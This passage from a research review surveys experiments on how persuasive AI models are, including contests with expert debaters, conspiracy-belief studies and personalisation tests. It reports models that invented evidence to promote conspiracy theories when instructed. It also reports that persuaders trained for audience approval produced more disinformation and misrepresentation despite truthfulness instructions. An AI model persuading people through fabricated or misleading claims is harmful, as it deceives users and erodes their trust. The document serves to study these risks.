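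Turn-taking may matter too. *Hidden in Plain Text* suggests that a fixed speaking order may favour models. In *Time to Talk* (2025), people played 21 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, knowing that one of the players was an AI. They played in a group chat without turns, so the AI had to decide when to speak as well as what to say. People who often play together also learn each other's habits, such as who goes quiet when lying. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) gives models a memory of earlier games to study whether they form reputations in the same way.

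Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, report a clear success against people in the game Avalon. Players on the Good side try to complete quests, while hidden Evil players try to sabotage them. Much of the game is logic. Suppose two of five players are Evil, and Alice and Bob's quest fails, as does Carol and Dave's. Each pair must contain an Evil player, so the fifth player, Eve, is Good. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 couldn't make this deduction.

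The researchers therefore built GRAIL, which splits the work between a probabilistic program and a language model. The program, trained on records of more than 100,000 games without their conversations, estimates how likely each player is to be Evil. The language model reads the chat, judges whether each estimate should go up or down, and writes GRAIL's messages. GRAIL approves a group for a quest only if it estimates that each member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

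GRAIL won 67% of its games against novice human players, who rated it as more helpful than some of their human teammates. In games between AI teams, it won an average of 75% when playing for Good, compared with 71% for the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for OpenAI's o4-mini. So a language model can be a persuasive and well-liked teammate while another program tracks whom to trust. GRAIL played only for Good, so it had to detect deception but did not have to deceive anyone.

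## How much do models change what people believe and do?

Someone trying to persuade another person may want them to support a policy or give money to a charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models persuade people better than skilled humans do. They ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets.

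### The contest with expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, targets rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. A program randomly assigned each target to a person who argued for the statement, a model that argued for it, or, as a control, a model that discussed something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell targets whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side.

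The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective strategy. The models faced five human groups:

- *Random laypeople* were 132 members of the British public from a paid survey site.
- *Selected laypeople* were 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
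- *Elite debaters* were 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. They chose the policies that they thought they could argue for best, and the other groups argued for the same ones.
- *Coached debaters* were 43 of those debaters, who came back for the second experiment.
- *Professional canvassers* were 19 employees of a British fundraising firm. Half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

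| Human group | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8 a conversation | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
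| Coached debaters | £30 | prizes up to £1,000, plus about £10 a conversation | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | prizes up to £1,000 | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders' pay for each conversation depended on how their effect compared with AI's, so they had good reason to try. AI still moved its targets by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did. Among targets who had opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to people.

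The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the target's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. (The 4.6 in the table uses AI's average over several experiments.)

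A few people might still match AI even if the average person does not, although the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 below AI's. That estimate is deliberately cautious: most persuaders held fewer than 30 conversations, which made their scores noisy, so the statistical model pulls them towards the group average. Without this adjustment, three of 318 individual scores were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the sixteen or so that chance alone would have produced if everybody had been exactly as good as AI.

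Jack Clark called the results "definitive" in *Import AI 462*. He co-founded Anthropic, which made the two most persuasive models, but his verdict seems fair for text conversations between strangers.

### Slowing the models down

AI had an obvious advantage in length and speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The second experiment tested how much this mattered by including models that had to write at a human length and speed.

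Delaying a message is easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average length they wanted, *p* is the share of the data they had already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. Suppose they want an average of 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

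Without their advantages in speed and length, the models were about as persuasive as well-prepared experts. The estimated difference between these limited models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, and the true figure probably lies between 1.7 points in the debaters' favour and 1.6 in the models'. The limited models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones.

Targets also rated their partners on scales from 0 to 100. The limits took about 12 points each off ratings of argument strength and of how much targets had learned, and 6 to 7 points off ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. The researchers conclude that the limits mainly affected information rather than warmth. That's probably right, but a 7-point drop in feeling understood isn't trivial, and the experiment can't show how much of the lost persuasion it caused.

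### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it makes more checkable claims per conversation. The limits cut the average from about 37 claims to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). This figure describes group averages, and individuals may respond very differently to the same number of claims.

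The count predicted persuasion better when it included false claims (0.89) than when it covered only accurate ones (0.75). Targets were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether targets felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

This strong correlation doesn't show that making more claims caused the greater persuasion, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how many claims each persuader made. People who make many claims may also know the subject better, type faster or argue more clearly. The researchers did randomly assign the speed limit, but it changed length, timing and the number of claims together. Models made so many claims partly because the researchers had told them to provide information.

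The simplest version of the theory doesn't easily explain why the limited models only tied with the coached debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies an average of four or five. The limited models made about twelve claims but were no more persuasive. The debaters must have had some other strength or persuaded more with each claim. Choosing claims to suit the person they were addressing could have made each one more persuasive, but the experiment didn't test for this.

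Even if more claims do persuade more people, the data don't show why. Each claim might add a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the target. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. None of these explanations requires the persuader to know what the target thinks, so all three would fit the MindGames result, in which o3 persuaded many people while asking them almost nothing.

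In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the target's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than they were. This suggests that social skill was not the deciding factor, though the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves. Some may have turned to stories because they had run out of facts, and some who reported listening well may not have done so.

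### What happens without the facts

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide better evidence about the effect of facts, because researchers have deliberately removed the facts. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) began this work by questioning the common view that believers can't be reasoned out of a conspiracy theory because they want to believe it. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot then argued against it. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, more than 2,000 people took part, belief fell by 20% on average, and the change lasted for at least two months.

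In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans and changed one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
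| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message written for the participant | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the model told more stories and appealed more to sympathy, such as by asking believers in a 9/11 conspiracy to think of the victims. It built as much rapport as in the standard version, but this didn't make up for the missing facts. When the model had to be brief or only inform, it kept its evidence and cut most of the rapport, and the effect was not detectably weaker.

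The version without facts also lacked sources and logical argument, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. Still, the result agrees with Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), which found that chatbots arguing for a candidate were far less persuasive when told not to use facts.

The results for short replies are compatible with those of the contest with debaters. The short replies contained half as many words and a third fewer claims (18 instead of 26), yet persuaded at least as well. In the contest, cutting claims by two thirds reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. If equal proportional cuts have equal effects, cutting a third of the claims should reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, and *Just the Facts* could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. Still, *Just the Facts*, the newer study, does not support the idea that more is always better. It suggests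 that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared conversations with a fixed list of facts, using theories about two news events that were less than two weeks old. Conversations reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with the list. Facts apparently work better when they are used to answer what the participant has said. That requires some understanding of the participant's argument, but it doesn't require modeling the participant's mind.

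### Does persuasion favour the truth?

The 2024 researchers worried that the same method could spread conspiracy theories, as MIT Sloan reported at the time. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with people who were unsure about a theory, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Three experiments with 2,724 Americans used GPT-4o, and a fourth with another 1,272 used newer models. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

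| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and its ordinary safeguards made little difference. One participant initially rated the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49%. The rating rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

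Corrections usually worked. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the corrections came right after the false claims, from a model that had the whole transcript, and the researchers had already told participants that the AI might have misled them. People who encounter a dishonest chatbot outside the study can't count on these conditions.

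Debunking did have one advantage in the first experiment, where it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour of a theory. Promoting a theory more often produced small changes. Perhaps it is easier to convince people that a theory might have some truth to it than to make them fully believe it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success at spreading theories by about two thirds. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it wouldn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory as instructed, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. Its remaining success shows how persuaders can mislead with accurate statements by emphasising suspicious details and leaving out context.

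When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 (not in the table) argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. So a capable model can have safeguards that work. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time. Fact-checking software rated 41% of Claude's supporting claims as false, and more than 80% of Grok's and Gemini's.

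The conversations affected what people would say in public differently from what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After a model argued for it, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points, and no model's increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe. That caution could limit the theory's spread on social media, but it wouldn't limit the effect of changed beliefs on how people vote, because votes are private.

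### Petitions and donations

People might change their ratings without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

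The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. A moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected, because there were so few cases and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced.

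The second experiment is more informative because it compared strategies directly. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it added the fewest signatures (16.2 points). The most effective strategy, which added 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, including stirring emotions, helping people plan exactly how they would act, and asking for small commitments first. So claim density may explain how AI changes opinions but not how it gets people to act.

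Opinions changed most among people who didn't support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. This plausibly explains the difference, since people who already agree need a reason to act now rather than more evidence.

The final experiment in the contest with human persuaders measured donations. Targets talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because an earlier study had found that this moves people to act.

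Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The share of Claude's targets who gave something was 6 percentage points higher, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more. The researchers report that Claude's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. That ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

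Targets also found Claude more empathetic than the canvassers and rated it higher on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, from emotion to information. Because Claude scored higher on every measure, the ratings may reflect only that it was more convincing overall. They also measure how Claude seemed to the targets, not whether it understood them.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 responded, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Targets from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had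 a detectable effect on how much they gave.

The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and roughly a third of the policy targets didn't answer. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to answer as people who had talked to a human, so the comparison between the two groups is probably sound.

Other studies have found slower fading, but over shorter periods. Vanguard quotes David Rand, who worked on the studies of voters, as saying that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The 2024 conspiracy study found hardly any fading after two months. Perhaps a good rebuttal permanently removes a reason for believing a conspiracy theory, while people keep hearing new arguments about politics. But nobody has compared the two kinds of belief over the same period.

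Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a change lasting for months can't just come from participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those may have been politeness, but most were probably real, temporary changes of mind, which can matter if the conversation takes place the day before an election.

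### Persuading people and reaching them

All these studies paid people to take part, and nearly all held their attention in a way that is hard to achieve elsewhere. Few voters would otherwise spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about a policy. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AIs "can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects influencing people in the real world to be harder than persuading them in a study.

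A message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it persuades each of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot moves people by 13 points but only 1% of voters talk to it, while an advertisement moves people by half a point and reaches 60%. Averaged over all voters, the chatbot's effect is 0.13 points and the advertisement's is 0.3. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that the number of people who see digital content generally varies far more than how persuasive it is.

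But hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots each week, sometimes to talk about politics, so a company that runs a popular one wouldn't have to find people willing to talk to it. Campaigns also reportedly use AI to text voters. Everyday chatbot conversations differ from those in the experiments because users choose the topic and the model usually has no instructions to persuade. How much they change people's views depends on how often people have them and whether the effects add up, which the experiments don't show.

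People might also learn to distrust chatbots, though distrust has so far offered only modest protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a chatbot corrected misconceptions about economic policy, and warning people that it was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that debunking worked equally well whether researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert.

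The conditions of the contest also favored AI. Canvassers normally talk to people on the doorstep, but in a text chat they couldn't use their voice, face or physical presence. The interface prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited. Their targets were strangers, so AI hasn't yet had to compete with a friend or family doctor, someone the target has reason to trust and who already knows what the target believes.

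## Do models persuade by adapting to the person?

If a model uses an understanding of its target, it should become more persuasive when it knows more about that target, so personalisation is the natural test. In MindGames, o3 persuaded people without tailoring what it told them, but those experiments were small. Much larger experiments have given models personal data about their targets and measured how much the data helped.

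The benefit depends on the targets as well as on the persuader. Suppose half of all targets respond best to one argument and half to another. The right argument moves a person by *m* + *d* points, and the wrong one by *m* − *d*. A persuader that picks the right argument for a share *q* of its targets then has an average effect of

*q*(*m* + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(*m* − *d*) = *m* + (2*q* − 1)*d*

If personal data raise that share from *q₀* to *q₁*, the gain is 2(*q₁* − *q₀*)*d*. For example, if *d* = 3 and the share rises from 50% to 70%, the gain is 1.2 points.

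A small gain could mean that people respond to arguments in much the same way, so that *d* is small, or that the conversation had already given the model enough information, so that *q₀* was high. It could also mean that the model can't use the data to predict which argument suits whom, and only this explanation would count against its social understanding.

### The levers study

The largest test is AISI's *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 models that argued for a position on it. The statements covered 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns without losing their pay. The researchers compared final opinions with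 those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. The simplest was to add the initial rating given by the person being persuaded, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt. The researchers also trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they used the same information to train a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be.

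On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point in any experiment. The true average gain is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points, so personalisation helps, but only very slightly and much less than other changes did.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the target | 0.4 | – |
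| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models, compared with other prompts |
| Reward model without personal data, open models | 2.3 | −2 |
| Training open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | +5 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 | −13 |

Larger models were also more persuasive. Persuasion rose by about 1.6 points with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training, which is less than the difference in persuasion between the two versions of GPT-4o.

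The prompts also test adaptation, because some require more attention to the person than others. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the target's values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the target's experiences and listens without judging. Both did worse than a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive, while the prompt to use facts did best. This could mean that listening and appealing to values don't help much, or that the models were bad at them. Hackenburg and colleagues allow for the second possibility by limiting their conclusion to these strategies as current AI carries them out.

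The reward model's effect is harder to interpret. The researchers trained the model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the target's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the number of checkable claims by about 1.15 per conversation. Across the different prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. If that rate applies here, the extra claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, and the rest must have come from something else, perhaps better claims or replies that suited the person better.

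The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. Across all conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But when the researchers prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive options they had tested would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

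The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive.

### GPT-4 with personal data

A smaller experiment seemed to show that personal data help a great deal. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate a person or GPT-4 online. Some of these opponents could see facts about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent. This means that when the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

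However, this figure compares GPT-4 given personal data with human debaters, not with GPT-4 without that data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites it as the gain over a persuader that had no data, and bases its own use of personalisation on what it calls a consensus.

The effect of the personal data alone is much less certain. GPT-4 with the data had 48.7% higher odds of success than GPT-4 without it, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2026) that raised the p-value to 0.07, so the difference is no longer significant by the usual standard.

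An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that GPT-4 clearly beat human debaters when it had personal data about its opponents and did not clearly beat them without it (p = 0.31). These results don't by themselves show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the gap between them is small enough to be chance.

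The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. The debate experiment's results are compatible with a small gain, a large one or none, and the levers study had about 85 times as many participants. If personal data did help more in the debates, the reason might be that a short debate gives a model less opportunity to learn about its opponent than seven turns of conversation do, so facts supplied in advance would be more useful.

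Studies of single messages are also mixed. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones, however many attributes it used. The paper suggests that the best case for a policy may depend little on the audience, or that GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what particular groups believe. In terms of the formula, either *d* is small or the data don't help GPT-4 choose. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say they never concluded that personalisation can't work. They add that later models or methods may well do better.

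*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. In both, appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. So the fit between message and reader matters, but a good generic message may already suit most readers. If it does, tailoring mainly adds the risk of a mismatch.

### What a profile leaves out

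On one reading of these results, models persuade much as people do, by giving reasons and facts that work on nearly everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information moved people's political views in the same direction largely regardless of their demographics and starting beliefs. They take the small gain from personalisation as further evidence that people respond alike. If that's right, the small gain is weak evidence of whether models understand people, because even a model that understood them perfectly would gain little by tailoring its arguments.

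Another reading is that a profile is a poor test of adaptation. A persuader who knows someone's age and party still doesn't know that they oppose a bus lane because their mother can't walk far from a parking space. The persuader may learn this only when the person mentions it, and can then address that concern.

The levers study found some evidence that models persuade by adapting to the person. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. The conspiracy experiments also found that conversation worked better than a fixed list of facts. But a conversation lasts longer than a short message and has room for more claims, so we can't attribute the whole difference to adaptation.

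One detail of the levers study seems to count against the second reading. Its simplest method gave the model the target's own explanation of their view, which is much better information than a demographic profile, but this added less than a point. However, models without the explanation could learn the same thing from what the target said, so the comparison may understate how much models used this information.

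To see adaptation more directly, researchers need to follow beliefs during the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues built PersuasionTrace to do this (*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, 2026). Real people talked to GPT-5, usually for four turns, and rated their belief after each of its messages. GPT-5 was persuasive on standard debate topics and on people's own decisions, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. It was also persuasive in spoken conversations.

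The researchers sorted 84 of the conversations by how belief changed. In 44, people finished about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. In the other 40, they finished about 44 points closer, after moving a long way early on and then drifting partly back.

People clearly differ in how much their beliefs change, but personalisation helps only if they also differ in what persuades them. The early jump doesn't suggest that the model gradually learns about the person, because its later messages should then be more effective. But the jump could have other causes, since a persuader is likely to use its best argument first and someone who has already moved 40 points has less far to go.

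PersuasionTrace also found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in 32 of its own conversations and in 750 of Salvi and colleagues' debates. Neither logic nor emotion had a clear overall association with persuasion. These are correlations in mostly small samples, so they don't establish that different people need different appeals.

The study also did not test whether GPT-5's messages depended on what the target said. Researchers could test this by giving some targets replies that GPT-5 wrote to somebody else on the same topic. If those replies worked just as well, adaptation within the conversation would matter little.

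### Training a persuader to model its audience

Training might teach models to adapt to the person they are persuading, whether or not today's models already do. This training takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually replace the human target with another language model.

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained small persuader models, with 3 billion parameters, on simulated targets. Before each message, the persuader received three likely objections to its position and an estimate of how much the target agreed with each. A separate classifier made these estimates from the conversation so far. The researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding messages that increased the target's agreement so that the persuader would produce more like them. The table gives one persuader's results against the target model it had trained with.

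| Training | Average rise in the target's agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, with likely objections | 11.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with objections and estimates of the target's agreement | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, with objections and the target's actual agreement | 19.4 |

The improvement came from estimating where the target stood, since a persuader with only a list of objections did worse than one trained with plain reinforcement learning. The benefit grew as the conversation went on. After ten turns, the persuader with estimates was 10.6 points ahead of the one trained without them, whose effect had stopped growing.

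Training was essential too. When the researchers gave the same information to the untrained version of the persuader, its score hardly changed (8.2 instead of 8.4). GPT-4o improved only from 10.2 to 11.7, and DeepSeek-R1 didn't improve. At least for these models, having information about a mind evidently isn't enough to use it well in an argument.

This is the best evidence that a model of the target can improve persuasion, but the target was a program. The advantage didn't always carry over to other programs. Against a Llama model it hadn't trained with, the persuader in the table did worse than the version with reinforcement learning alone (11.3 points compared with 12.9). The study didn't test persuasion on people, who only judged from 100 transcripts what the simulated target now thought. They agreed with the target's own report 78% of the time.

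Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, started from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which asks how much a persuader should reveal to someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose a buyer thinks that a used car has a 30% chance of being sound, and will buy only if the chance is at least 50%. A garage that works for the seller announces in advance how it will decide which cars pass inspection. If it passes only sound cars, the buyer buys 30% of the time. If it also passes three in seven of the unsound ones, a pass means that the car is sound with probability

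0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The buyer now buys 60% of the time. But if the buyer actually needs to be 60% sure, they never buy under the same rule. The best amount to reveal therefore depends on what the target believes and how sure they need to be.

In one study, the persuader and target were both language models, and the target rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1 moved a Llama model by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 with three. Reinforcement learning raised a small persuader's effect over three messages from 0.21 to 0.38. Without any training, the same persuader moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points, so changing the target mattered far more. The most common strategies mainly involved giving information, such as citing evidence. Because the training prompts told the persuader what the target believed and valued, the study doesn't test whether a model can find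 this out. Its 45 human participants only checked whether the target's reactions in transcripts were reasonable.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) of Stanford trained two small models to compete for the approval of a simulated audience with 20 different personalities. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. One method trained them on whichever message the audience preferred, and another also trained them to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. This extra training helped only slightly. In direct contests, the models that had it won an average of 50.2% of the time in sales, 51.2% in elections and 51.6% on social media.

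As the models became more successful, dishonest and otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to be truthful. For example, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.3%. The exception was the other model's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With a second simulated audience, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased again, but the other results were mixed. The danger is real, though the rates were low and the pattern depended on the audience.

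El and Zou ran one test with people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so some of what a model learns from a simulated audience works on humans. But every member of the simulated audience saw the same messages, so the models learned what pleases an audience in general, not how to adapt to an individual.

A persuader trained against an ordinary language model playing the target could also learn to repeat itself instead of learning to understand people. PersuasionTrace compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated at every turn that the claim was true (or false). Ordinary language models playing the target changed their stated beliefs more in response to the repetition. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the target by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. Moore and colleagues also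 built a target that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and updates it by rule. GPT-5's arguments moved this target more than repetition did.

### Do models get enough practice?

There is a more general argument that models will stay socially weak. Children learn what changes people's minds partly by trying things and seeing what happens, but language models learn mostly from text that other people wrote. That text shows which words tend to accompany which reactions, which can mislead a persuader, just as Harold's use of the south door would mislead Grace if she urged him to use it. Models can practise mathematics and programming with automatic checks on their answers, but they have no comparable way to try something on a person, find out what the person then believes, and try again. On this view, they could become brilliant at mathematics and still be poor at working out what to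 say to whom.

o3's failure to ask the right questions in MindGames fits this argument. So does the finding that untrained models made little use of what ToMAP told them about the target.

One reply is that general intelligence may be enough. Besides people's reactions, human writing records what people tried and how it turned out, in novels, memoirs and negotiations. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people even say which reply changed their mind. A sufficiently capable reasoner might learn what causes beliefs from other people's attempts, as a historian can learn about diplomacy without serving as an ambassador. GPT-5's success at planting false beliefs in the characters of NCP-ExploreToM makes this more plausible, although those characters formed beliefs by very simple rules.

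Another reply is that models will get the practice from their users. Each message a chatbot sends is an attempt to affect someone, and the user's next message gives some evidence of the result. The levers study's reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, far fewer than a popular chatbot handles in a day, yet it made open models noticeably more persuasive. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations didn't have this effect, which suggests that models need feedback on what works more than good examples.

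But chat logs provide worse feedback than the researchers had. The study's participants reported their opinions before and after, while a log usually shows only whether the user pushed back, said thank you or kept talking. A model trained on these signals could learn to please people without learning to change their beliefs. The reward model also added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

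The last reply is that persuasion may not need social skill. If the same evidence moves nearly everyone, a model that knows plenty of facts can be very persuasive without any practice at reading people. On this view, models may remain socially weak, but that would not limit their influence very much. Social weakness would still limit them in cases like MindGames, where a fact that wins over one person can put off another, and in any negotiation where the other side doesn't reveal its aims.

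## Do models see through other people's motives, status and pressure?

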